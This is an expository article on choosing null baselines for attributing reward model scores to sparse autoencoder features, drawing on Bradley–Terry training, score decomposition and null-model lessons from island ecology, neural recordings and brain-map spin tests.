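# Null baselines for feature-level attribution in reward model interpretability

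## What it means to credit a reward to a feature

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to give any prompt and response a single numerical score. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes responses and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, so errors in the scores affect the chatbot's behavior.

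Such errors are common. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two collections of human preferences and found that the models memorize shortcuts specific to each collection. In one collection, whose responses came from 21 chatbots, the identity of the chatbot was the strongest predictor of how well the reward model judged a pair of responses. You cannot see this from the score alone. Interpretability researchers therefore look inside the model for *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a recognizable property of the text, and credit the score to them. An attribution might say that a response gained 1.0 for citing a source and lost 0.4 for rambling.

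The procedure yields a ranked list of features for any model, including one that has learned nothing. To guard against this, researchers use a *null baseline*, in which they repeat the analysis on a version of the system without the structure in question and check whether the result differs. What counts as a difference depends on what the attribution measures, and the term "attribution" is used for at least three quantities.

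### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a rater's mark for the better one. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". No rater needs to write down a score, so training has to recover scores from comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a latent strength $p_i$ for each item, with item $i$ beating item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into

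$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen response a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the chance is 88% and the loss 0.13.

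The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. As Lambert points out, adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. The level of a score therefore means nothing by itself, and a feature that adds the same amount to both scores has no effect on the preference, however large that amount is.

The score comes out of the network in a simple way. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer adds something to that vector. This running vector is the hidden state; in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models that much of the reward model work uses, it has 4,096 coordinates. An ordinary language model turns the last hidden state into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that final part off and put a *reward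 head* in its place, a single linear map with a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token of the response. Everything the model has worked out about the response must pass through this one dot product.

Some reward models have no linear head. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models with a linear head from generative ones, which write a critique or express their judgement through token probabilities and so have no $w$ to project onto. Other models fall in between. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scores 19 objectives and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt, so its effective $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. Nadaf (2026) instead uses the average of the 19 directions in *reward-lens*, a software library that adapts interpretability tools to reward models.

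### Sparse autoencoders

A single coordinate of $h$ seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rebuilds hidden states out of a large stock of learned directions while using only a few of them at a time. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list of activations $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds the results up:

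$$\hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The set of directions is the *dictionary*, and a feature is one of these directions together with its activation. Training minimizes the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Sparsity comes either from a penalty on the activations or from a hard rule, as in the TopK SAE, which keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie et al., 2025) trained a TopK SAE on the activations of a safety reward model, with 16,384 features and 64 active at once. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) took SAEs with 131,072 features per layer that other researchers had trained on the Llama language model, and applied them to reward models derived from it. In both cases, the SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and the training objective did not involve the reward. A feature can therefore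 help reconstruct $h$ without affecting the score. Features also come without labels, so a researcher collects the passages on which a feature is most active and asks a language model what they have in common.

### Splitting the score

No SAE rebuilds $h$ perfectly. Write $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ for what it misses, so that $h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$, and put this into the formula for the score:

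$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b \;+\; w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

The sum runs over features, the next two terms are the same for every response, and the last is the part of the score that no feature accounts for. Nadaf gives this decomposition without the error term and with an "approximately equal" sign. For a preference pair the constants drop out:

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i (f_i^A - f_i^B)(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B).$$

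A toy example has three coordinates, three features, no constants and no error, with $w = (2, -1, 0)$. One feature is active when a response cites a source, another when it rambles, and a third when it is in English. Response A cites a source, response B rambles, and both are in English.

| Feature | Direction $d$ | $w \cdot d$ | Activation in A | Activation in B | Adds to A | Adds to B | Adds to A − B |
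|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rambles | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Is in English | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Score | | | | | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The English feature makes the largest contribution to A's score, more than half of the total. It adds exactly as much to B's score, so it doesn't explain why A wins. A correct explanation of A's score would therefore list the feature first, while a correct explanation of the preference would omit it.

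### Three numbers called attribution

The *reward alignment* of a feature is the product $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how far the feature's direction points along the reward head. It can be computed from the weights alone, without running the model. For the citing feature it is 2, so each unit of activation adds two points to the score. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is easier to compare across models. The three cosines in the toy case are 0.89, −0.45 and 0.54. Alignment doesn't depend on how often or how strongly a feature is active, so even the feature with the highest alignment in the dictionary may never be active on a scored response.

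Multiplying $w \cdot d_i$ by the activation $f_i$ gives the *reward contribution*, $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, for one response. For a preference pair, the contribution is the difference of two such terms. These are the last three columns of the table. Contributions add up to the score, apart from the constants and the error, so we can speak of a feature's share.

The *intervention effect* is how far the score moves when a researcher removes, adds or rescales the feature inside the model and lets the rest of the computation run again. Sun and colleagues set ten formatting features to zero in the hidden states of six Llama-based reward models and rescored the responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) multiplies the activations of suspect features by zero or a negative number. In the toy case, removing the citing feature from A lowers the score by 1.0, which equals the feature's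 contribution. In two real reward models, however, Nadaf found that the contributions of whole layer components hardly predicted their intervention effects.

Some published rankings use none of these. Shi and colleagues add up each feature's activation over all chosen responses, $h_i^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and rank features by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

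where the constant $C$ keeps rare features from getting extreme values. The reward head does not appear in the formula. The number measures how strongly a feature goes with the human labels, which is a fact about the data as the network represents them. Picture a fourth feature in the toy model with direction $(0, 0, 1)$. It could be active on every chosen response and never on a rejected one, and so top the ranking, while its contribution to every score was exactly zero.

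### Where the formula stops being exact

The decomposition is exact only if the dictionary describes the vector that the reward head multiplies by $w$. In practice, three things usually prevent this.

Final normalization is the easiest to overlook. Most transformers rescale the hidden state just before the head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) writes the usual operation, LayerNorm, as

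$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)x + \beta,$$

where $\sigma(x)$ now stands for the spread of the vector's coordinates and $d$ for their number. The centering and the learned gains $\gamma$ are fixed, so they fold into the weights: multiply each coordinate of $w$ by its gain, subtract the mean, and use the result in place of $w$ for any dictionary that sits before the normalization. The division by $\sigma(x)$ does not fold in, because it differs from one response to the next. Nadaf treats the whole normalization as absorbed into $w$ and calls the resulting mismatch small, on the ground that it hardly changes the layer at which a preference takes shape. That is reassuring about layers. Unequal gains could still reorder individual features.

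The toy model shows how much the division can matter. Llama models use a simpler version that skips the centering and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. The example uses this version with all gains set to 1. Response A has $h = (1.1, 0, 0.8)$, with root mean square 0.785, and response B has $h = (0.6, 1, 0.8)$, with root mean square 0.816. The scores become 2.80 for A and 0.24 for B. The English feature is equally active in both responses, but it now adds 1.53 to A and 1.47 to B, so it contributes slightly to the preference. Removing it from A leaves $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and shrinks the divisor to 0.289. The score then *rises* by 0.66 to 3.46, even though the feature's contribution was +1.53.

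Measurements on language models suggest that this effect also matters beyond small example vectors. Direct logit attribution is the language-model counterpart of the reward contribution. It uses a word's output direction in place of $w$ and freezes the normalization at its original scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that its estimates for the attention heads of a GPT-2 model differed from the measured direct effect by 49% on average, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without LayerNorm, the estimates matched the measurements exactly. The size of the error may differ in a reward model, but the normalization that causes it is present there too.

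The formula $w \cdot d_i$ also leaves out what later layers do with a feature. Shi and colleagues placed their SAE three quarters of the way up the network, and Sun and colleagues worked in the first ten of 32 layers. Every layer adds to the hidden state, so a direction present at layer 5 persists to the end, and $w \cdot d_i$ describes that direct path correctly. But the layers above may also amplify the direction, cancel it, or turn it into another direction on which the score depends far more. The head's input is the hidden state of the last token, so a feature active on a word in the middle of the response has no direct path to the score. It can act only through later attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Multiplying an activation averaged over the whole response by $w \cdot d_i$ therefore gives a number with no exact meaning.

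A few researchers avoid the problem by building new reward models. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) remove the layers above the SAE and train the head on its activations, which makes the sum exact. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a small head to the projections onto selected SAE directions. However, an exact account of either model does not explain the scores of a conventional reward model already in use.

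The third obstacle is that the reconstruction error has structure, so it may not average out over many responses as random noise would. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, a linear function of the hidden state predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Large SAEs also mostly failed on the same passages as small ones. Such an error can differ systematically between chosen and rejected responses, and then part of the preference sits in $w \cdot (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$ and is not credited to any feature.

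Sun and colleagues replaced the hidden states of one reward model layer with their SAE reconstructions, without changing any features, and measured how much the score moved. In layers 0 to 9 it moved by 0.65 to 1.14 points. By comparison, Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points between the two responses of a pair on a later release of the same model. Some of the shift may be the same for both responses and cancel out, but absolute changes per response can't show whether it does. Above layer 9 the reconstructions got much worse. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward training, which they think changed the upper layers most. But their appendix reports that the same SAEs reconstruct the original language model about as well as they reconstruct the reward model at the same depths, which suggests that the SAEs themselves are the more likely cause. In either case, the borrowed SAEs are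 least accurate in the layers closest to the head, where the formula leaves out the least.

Reconstruction error also affects interventions. If a researcher zeroes a feature and feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model, the change in score combines the effect of removing the feature with the effect of omitting the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The researcher can separate these effects by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original hidden state instead, or by measuring the change relative to the score of the unedited reconstruction.

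### Why a top ten needs something to beat

Even after a researcher has dealt with all of this, sorting the dictionary by any of the three quantities will always produce a top ten. Sun and colleagues chose their ten from ten layers of 131,072 features each, or about 1.3 million candidates. With that many candidates, the top features will look impressive for purely statistical reasons. Even if we drew only 16,384 values from a normal distribution, one for each feature in the *SAFER* dictionary, about eleven would lie more than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Any one of these would look like a discovery if seen alone, but chance produces enough of them to fill the top ten.

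Reading a feature's automatic description does not reliably show what the feature responds to, because a language model can usually find something to say about any set of passages. One of the features that Sun and colleagues selected is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its description is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Another responds to asterisks and underscores used for emphasis, but its description is about data structures and functions in Python. Both descriptions fit the example passages fairly well, since advertisements use bold type and programmers write in Markdown, but neither mentions the formatting that activates the feature. The researchers knew to look for formatting. Someone who had started from the descriptions would have reported that the reward model's scores depended on product highlights and Python.

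The attributions still need a comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that if the usual quality measures detect learned features, a fully trained SAE should clearly outscore one with parts frozen at random values. The same reasoning applies to attributions. The researcher picks a *test statistic*, one number that sums up the claim, such as the share of the score gap that the ten largest contributions account for. The researcher then computes that number on the real system and on many null baselines, each of which repeats the analysis on a system without the claimed structure. For instance, one could replace $w$ with a random vector, rank all the features again, and take the new top ten.

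The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the real one when the structure is absent. If 30 out of 1,000 random heads give their top ten features at least as large a share as the real head does, the p-value is about 0.03. If 600 of them do, the real top ten's share is ordinary, even if the feature descriptions are convincing. A p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, and a small one is evidence only against the particular null used to compute it.

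Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 top-ranked features and 100 randomly drawn ones for relevance to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. The top-ranked features clustered near 5, while the random ones spread across the scale, so the ranking finds safety-related features better than random selection does. The comparison does not test whether the reward depends on those features, because neither the ranking nor the rating used the reward head.

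## Stating the claim and choosing what the null keeps fixed

A null baseline tests a claim only if it removes the structure the claim is about. For example, testing whether the reward depends on a feature requires a comparison with a different reward head. Most claims about reward model features take one of five forms, and each needs a different null baseline.

| Claim | Null baseline | What changes | What stays the same |
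|---|---|---|---|
| The reward head uses this feature | Randomized head | The weight vector $w$ | Hidden states, dictionary, activations |
| The dictionary found real units | Random dictionary | Feature directions or activation patterns | Hidden states, reward head, size of the dictionary |
| The feature tracks preference | Shuffle null | Which response an activation, score or label belongs to | The model, and each feature's set of activations |
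| Training created it | Untrained or pre-reward model | The network's weights | Architecture, data, every step of the analysis |
| Changing it changes the score for this reason | Matched random features | Which feature the researcher edits | Firing rate, size of the edit, position in the text |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, also argues that nulls should match claims in interpretability generally. The nulls it lists as easy to run include random weights throughout the network, random weights in a single block, and a random rotation of the hidden states, each suited to a different question. It also describes "estimand/claim mismatch", an error in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. For example, a researcher shows that a simple classifier can predict a concept from the hidden states, then reports that the network computes the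 concept.

The fourth feature of the toy model, whose direction the reward head ignores, can produce this error. Suppose that in 20 preference pairs it is active on every chosen response and on no rejected one. If we shuffle the labels by flipping a coin for each pair, the probability of such a perfect match is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, so we can correctly conclude that the feature tracks preference. But its reward alignment is exactly zero, and every random head gives an alignment at least as large in absolute value, so the p-value against randomized heads is 1, which is also correct.

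*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction between represented and used information to neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

The claim that training created a feature is ambiguous until the researcher says which training. A network with random weights lacks everything a model could learn from any training, while the pre-reward model lacks only what it would have learned from preferences. If the language model already had a feature for bold text, that feature would pass a comparison with the untrained network but fail one with the pre-reward model, so it would be wrong to credit it to the human raters.

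The last claim in the table is the hardest to test. Removing a feature may change the score only because any edit of that size damages the hidden state. Removing matched random features measures how large that change is. Even if removing the feature changes the score more, that doesn't establish what the feature does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing the circuits downstream. To support a claim about why a feature affects the score, the researcher needs a prediction that doesn't follow from other explanations. For example, if a feature raises the score because of the format of citations and not their accuracy, removing it should lower the score as much for a response with invented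 sources as for one with real sources.

It helps to write out the full claim before choosing a null. "The model rewards citations" is too vague to test. A testable version is: "In test pairs where only one response cites a source, the citation feature contributes more to the score gap, on average, than it would under a head that had learned nothing about preferences." This version specifies what to measure, which responses to measure it on, and what the null must lack, which is anything learned about preferences.

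The researcher still has to decide how to randomize. A random head can match $w$ in length alone, or in both length and spread of scores. A shuffle can move activations among all responses or only between the two responses of a pair. These choices can reverse the result, as ecologists found in a dispute that lasted more than 20 years.

### Species on islands

In 1975 Jared Diamond described pairs of bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that never lived on the same island. Some islands had one species and some had the other, a pattern he called a checkerboard. He took such patterns as evidence of "assembly rules", by which competition determines which species can live together.

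Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that nobody had worked out how many checkerboards to expect without competition. They compared tables of which species lived on which islands with random tables that kept the number of islands for each species and the number of species on each island. Many of the real tables resembled the random ones. Connor and Simberloff concluded that one could not infer assembly rules from the patterns.

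A small calculation shows why chance is a serious competitor here. Suppose there are 20 islands and that each species lives on five of them, chosen at random. The probability that two species never meet is

$$\binom{15}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} = \frac{3003}{15504} \approx 0.19.$$

Twenty such species form 190 pairs, so about 37 pairs would be perfect checkerboards with no competition at all.

Counting perfect checkerboards is also fragile, since one stray bird on one island destroys a checkerboard. Lewi Stone and Alan Roberts proposed a more forgiving measure in 1990. If species $i$ lives at $R_i$ sites, species $j$ at $R_j$, and they share $S$ of them, the pair's checkerboard score is

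$$C_{ij} = (R_i - S)(R_j - S).$$

This is the number of ways to pick one site that has only $i$ and one that has only $j$. The score for the whole table, the C-score, is the average over all pairs of species. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, illustrates the methods with this made-up table:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 | Total |
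|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Species D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Species A and C share no site, so they score 3 × 2 = 6. A and E share two sites and score 1 × 1 = 1. B lives only at site 2, where A lives too, so A and B score 2 × 0 = 0. The scores for the ten pairs add up to 17, which gives a C-score of 1.7.

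To judge whether 1.7 is high, we need random tables with the same totals. One way to make them is by swapping. Find two species and two sites such that each species lives at a different one of the two sites, and let them trade places. A lives at site 1 but not at site 5, and C lives at site 5 but not at site 1:

| | Site 1 before | Site 5 before | Site 1 after | Site 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
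| Species A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each species still lives at one of the two sites and each site still has one of the two species, so every total in the full table is unchanged. But C now shares a site with E, which lowers their score from 6 to 2, and A shares one fewer site with E, which raises theirs from 1 to 4. The C-score falls to 1.6. Gotelli made 1,000 swaps to move well away from the original table, then scored the table after each further swap. These scores form the null distribution.

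### How the constraint changes the result

Keeping both totals is only one option. A null can treat all species as equally common, keep their totals only on average, or keep them exactly, and it can do the same with the sites. Gotelli tested all nine combinations on random tables in which species had no effect on each other. The tables used totals from a real dataset, 17 species of finch on 19 West Indian islands. A sound test should call about 10% of such tables non-random, 5% at each end of the distribution. With the C-score, the false-positive rates were:

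| | Sites equal | Site totals kept on average | Site totals kept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equal | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Species totals kept on average | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| Species totals kept exactly | 8% | 27% | 10% |

The most important choice is whether the null keeps the species totals exactly. When two species share no site, their score is $R_i R_j$, and for a given number of occurrences the sum of these products is largest when all species are equally common. A null that evens out the totals therefore tends to produce high C-scores, and real tables, with a few widespread species and many rare ones, look unusual by comparison. The researcher then rejects the null because of the undisputed fact that some finches are more common than others.

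These error rates depend partly on how Gotelli built the random tables. Three of the four kinds kept the species totals exactly. The null that shuffles everything should reject about 10% of the tables generated by its own method, so for its average to reach 76%, it must have rejected about 98% of the other three kinds. The rates thus measure how well each null performs when some species are more common than others. Species differ in this way on nearly any group of islands, as do features in nearly any SAE dictionary.

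Each p-value here is the share of random tables that scored at least as high as the real finch table.

| | Real table | Everything shuffled | Species totals kept | Both totals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checkerboards | 91 | 71.2 (p = 0.001) | 94.9 (p = 0.87) | 89.3 (p = 0.24) |
| C-score | 3.79 | 7.21 (p = 1.00) | 2.93 (p < 0.001) | 2.75 (p < 0.001) |

The finches form far more checkerboards than chance would produce if we shuffle everything, but the excess disappears if we keep the species totals. The finches' C-score is far below the average of the fully shuffled tables but well above that of the constrained ones. Gotelli trusts the C-score with both totals kept, and concludes that the finches share islands less than expected but show no tendency toward perfect checkerboards.

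Some published findings lost significance or reversed when researchers used a better null. In 1993, ecologists reported that functional groups of desert rodents followed an assembly rule, but their null implicitly treated all species as equally common. Two later reanalyses adjusted for how common and how widespread each species was, and the pattern was no longer significant. Ecologists had also observed that islands tend to have fewer species per genus than mainlands, and had explained this by competition between close relatives. But any small sample of species has fewer per genus, just as a small hand of cards has fewer cards per suit. *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) reports that once researchers allowed for this, islands had slightly more species per genus than expected.

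### When the null contains the effect

Critics of Connor and Simberloff objected that their null was too strict. Robert Colwell and David Winkler warned in 1984 that a null can contain the effect it is meant to test, which they called the Narcissus effect. Suppose competition has reduced a bird's range from 15 islands to three. A null that keeps the totals puts the bird on three islands in every random table, so the loss of the other 12 can never show up as unusual. J. Bastow Wilson later used the name "Jack Horner effect" for the opposite fault, a null that is easily rejected even when the data are random.

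Gotelli tested how much a strict null hides by taking a table full of perfect checkerboards and scrambling it a little at a time. With both row and column totals kept fixed in the null, the C-score still detected the pattern until about half of the cells had moved. A test that keeps the totals fixed can therefore still detect some effects of competition, but it misses any effect on the totals themselves, and scrambling within rows cannot show how much is missed.

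Some statistics can't be tested at all against a null that keeps the totals fixed. The variance ratio, which measures how much the number of species varies from site to site, depends only on those totals, so it is the same in every random table. Reward model researchers can easily set up a test with this fault. Reward alignment depends only on the weights, so shuffling activations across responses doesn't change it. Shuffling doesn't change a feature's average contribution over a set of responses either, because it only reorders the activations being averaged. It does change the difference in contribution between chosen and rejected responses, so a shuffle can test that difference.

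Colwell and Winkler, as quoted in McClain (2007), test whether real patterns differ from "patterns generated by a particular model of the world". This is narrower than testing whether they differ from random patterns, and "random" alone doesn't specify a null hypothesis. Gotelli adds that the null model may contain as much structure as the data and the biology justify, provided that it leaves out the mechanism under test.

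Rejecting one such model also gives little evidence about what is true instead. Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, found that a single null could classify the same table as segregated, aggregated and nested at once. (In a nested table, the species on poor islands are a subset of those on rich ones.) Any table with pairs of species that avoid each other also contains pairs that occur together. They say this casts doubt on earlier conclusions about whole tables drawn from the C-score with both totals kept, the combination Gotelli had recommended, and they suggest looking at individual pairs. For a reward model, a significant result for the dictionary as a whole would likewise be weak evidence about any one feature.

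### From islands to responses

The comparison with ecology carries over almost exactly, with features as species and responses as sites. A 1 in the table means the feature is active on the response. A row total is the number of responses on which a feature is active, which equals its firing rate times the number of responses. A column total is the number of features active on one response.

Some SAE features are active on most responses, and many are active on almost none. Gotelli's looser nulls failed in this situation. If a researcher compares a common feature with random features that are mostly rare, the common one will co-occur with more things and contribute to more scores, so it will beat the null only because it is common. Keeping row totals fixed prevents this.

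How to treat column totals depends on how the researcher represents a response. With the TopK SAE that Shi and colleagues used, every column adds up to 64 if the last token represents each response. Shuffling each feature separately across responses keeps the row totals but lets the column totals vary. If most active features are rare, the number active on a response would have a standard deviation of nearly 8, so some responses would have 50 and others 78, which the SAE cannot produce. In Gotelli's tests, this kind of error in the totals mattered little for the C-score, which had an error rate of 8% with equal site totals and 10% with exact ones. It matters more for a statistic that sums contributions over a whole response, because a response with 78 active features has more terms to add.

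The swap solves the problem if each feature's activation value moves with it, since activations are not just 0 or 1. Suppose feature $i$ has activation 3.1 on response A and is inactive on B, while feature $j$ has activation 0.4 on B and is inactive on A. After the swap, $i$ has 3.1 on B and $j$ has 0.4 on A. Each feature keeps its full set of activations, and each response keeps its number of active features. The sum of activations on each response changes, however, so hidden states rebuilt from the swapped activations no longer have a realistic size. A researcher who needs realistic sizes too can restrict swaps to activations of similar strength, which leaves fewer possible tables.

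Many analyses instead count a feature as active on a response if it is active on any token. Column totals then depend on response length. A feature that is active on each token with a probability of 1%, independently of everything else, will be active somewhere in 63% of 100-token responses and 98% of 400-token responses. Longer responses therefore tend to have more active features, just as larger islands tend to have more species. If raters preferred longer responses, even this meaningless feature would seem to track preference. A null that keeps column totals fixed allows for the difference in length, since long responses keep their many active features in every shuffled table.

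Gotelli's second dataset shows that this constraint can also be wrong. The data came from 25 identical ant traps in a Virginia field, 13 of which caught nothing. The C-score was significant (p = 0.007) when the null made each trap's chance of receiving an ant proportional to its real catch, but not when the null treated the traps as equal (p = 0.68). The proportional null never put an ant into an empty trap, which makes sense for a barren island but not for one of 25 identical traps. Gotelli therefore recommends treating sites as equal for standardized samples and keeping each site's exact total for islands that really differ. Responses cut to the same number of tokens and encoded by an SAE without a fixed $K$ are like the traps, while whole responses of different lengths are like the islands.

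### Surrogate data for neural populations

Keeping row and column totals is not enough if the data have other known structure. Neuroscientists met this problem when they began to record many neurons at once. They arranged the recordings in a three-way table of neurons, times and experimental conditions, and looked for patterns in the whole population. But a neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with each other, and similar conditions produce similar activity. Shuffling the table destroys all of this structure, so almost any pattern in the original data will look significant, even if it reflects only smoothness and correlation.

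Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a stricter comparison in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They generated surrogate data, artificial recordings with the same means as the real ones and the same covariances across neurons, times and conditions. One of their methods draws from the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random distribution that satisfies those constraints. A finding counts as new only if it is stronger in the real recordings than in the surrogates.

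They applied this to two known findings. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers had found combinations of neurons that separately tracked a stimulus and the animal's decision about it. The surrogate data contained such combinations too, so means and covariances were enough to explain them. One can still use these combinations to read out a decision, but they aren't evidence of anything beyond those simpler features. In the motor cortex, researchers had found that population activity during reaching movements follows rotation-like dynamics. The surrogates showed this much more weakly, so means and covariances did not fully explain that finding.

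Covariance can also produce large attributions in a reward model. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the head weights them equally, $w = (1, 1)$. The first coordinate accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance in the score. A null that scrambled values between the coordinates would give them equal variance and an expected share of 50% each. The real share would be far above that, but entirely because the hidden states vary more along the first coordinate, since the head weights both the same.

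A randomized head avoids this mistake because it multiplies the real hidden states. A researcher who replaces the hidden states themselves has to reproduce their covariance, for example by drawing vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Those vectors are suitable for testing whether an SAE needs more than correlated noise to find its features, but not for testing whether two coordinates of the hidden state are correlated, because the null keeps those correlations.

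### Spinning a brain map

Smoothness causes problems even in a simple correlation. Brain imaging studies often compare maps of the cortex, such as one of its thickness and one of a gene's activity. Neighboring regions have similar values within each map, so they are not independent observations.

The effect on false positives can be very large. Suppose each map has 400 regions, but the values come in patches of ten, so only about 40 are independent. The correlation between two unrelated maps will then have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{40} = 0.158$. A test that shuffles the 400 regions individually estimates it as $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so any correlation beyond ±0.098 counts as significant at the 5% level. Unrelated maps exceed that limit 54% of the time. A null that kept the patches together would put the limit near ±0.31 and give the intended 5% false positive rate.

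Aaron Alexander-Bloch and colleagues described a way to keep the patches together in *On testing for spatial correspondence between maps of human brain structure and function* (2018). Software inflates each half of the cortex into a sphere. The researcher then rotates one map by a random angle, reads off the new value at each region, and recomputes its correlation with the other map. Repeating this gives the null distribution for what is now called the spin test. Rotation leaves the patches intact and changes only where they lie relative to the other map. The method is imperfect because part of each sphere corresponds to the inner surface where the two halves of the brain join, which has no cortical data, and rotation moves this gap onto regions that need values.

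Ross Markello and Bratislav Misic compared ten published nulls for brain maps in 2021, using simulated maps for which they knew the right answer. Nulls that didn't preserve the maps' smoothness had consistently high false-positive rates. Nulls that preserved it did much better but still produced too many false positives. Ecologists have a similar problem with spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby sites to have similar species, which Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) count among the remaining challenges for null models.

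Neighboring tokens in a text also tend to have similar activations. Features for legal language and formal tone, for example, may both be active throughout one paragraph and inactive in the next. If a researcher correlates the two features over 400 tokens and shuffles single tokens to get a null, the calculation above applies with tokens in place of regions. Unrelated features would pass about half the time if their activity came in runs of around ten tokens. The counterpart of a spin is a circular shift, in which the researcher moves one feature's series of activations by a random number of tokens and wraps the end around to the start. This keeps every run intact, except for one that may break where the ends join. Circular shifts need long responses, because a 30-token response allows only 29 shifts, most of them nearly identical to a neighboring one.

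### Too loose and too tight

The same rule explains the finches, the neurons and the brain maps. The null should keep everything that would still be true if the claim were false, and randomize the rest. If it leaves out some of that ordinary structure, it is too loose, and almost any result will beat it. If it keeps part of the effect, it is too tight, and real findings fail the test.

The rule is easier to apply to some claims than others. For the claim that the reward head uses a feature, the null should keep the feature's firing rate, direction and correlations with other features, because the feature would still have all of these if the head did not use it. It's less clear what to keep for the claim that preference training made a feature important. Training could have done so partly by making the feature fire more often, and a comparison with a null that has the same firing rate would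 miss that part. The researcher can test the two parts separately, by comparing firing rates with the pre-reward model and comparing contributions at equal firing rates.

SAEs with large dictionaries often split one concept into several similar features, so a dictionary might hold a dozen features for citations. If the researcher compares one of them with random features that match it very closely, some of the matches will be other citation features, which affect the score for the same reason. The tested feature will then look ordinary, and closer matching will make it look more so. Excluding features whose directions are close to the tested feature's would reduce this problem.

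When the right constraints aren't obvious, Gotelli recommends running several nulls with different degrees of randomness and noting where the result changes. For the finches, the excess of checkerboards disappeared when the null kept the species totals, so it came from differences in how common the species were. A researcher could likewise shuffle a reward model feature's activations over all responses, then only among responses of similar length, then only within pairs. If the feature stops being significant at the length step, length is the likely explanation. Gotelli acknowledges the danger that researchers will search for a null that supports what they already believe. Choosing the main null in advance and reporting all of them reduces that danger.

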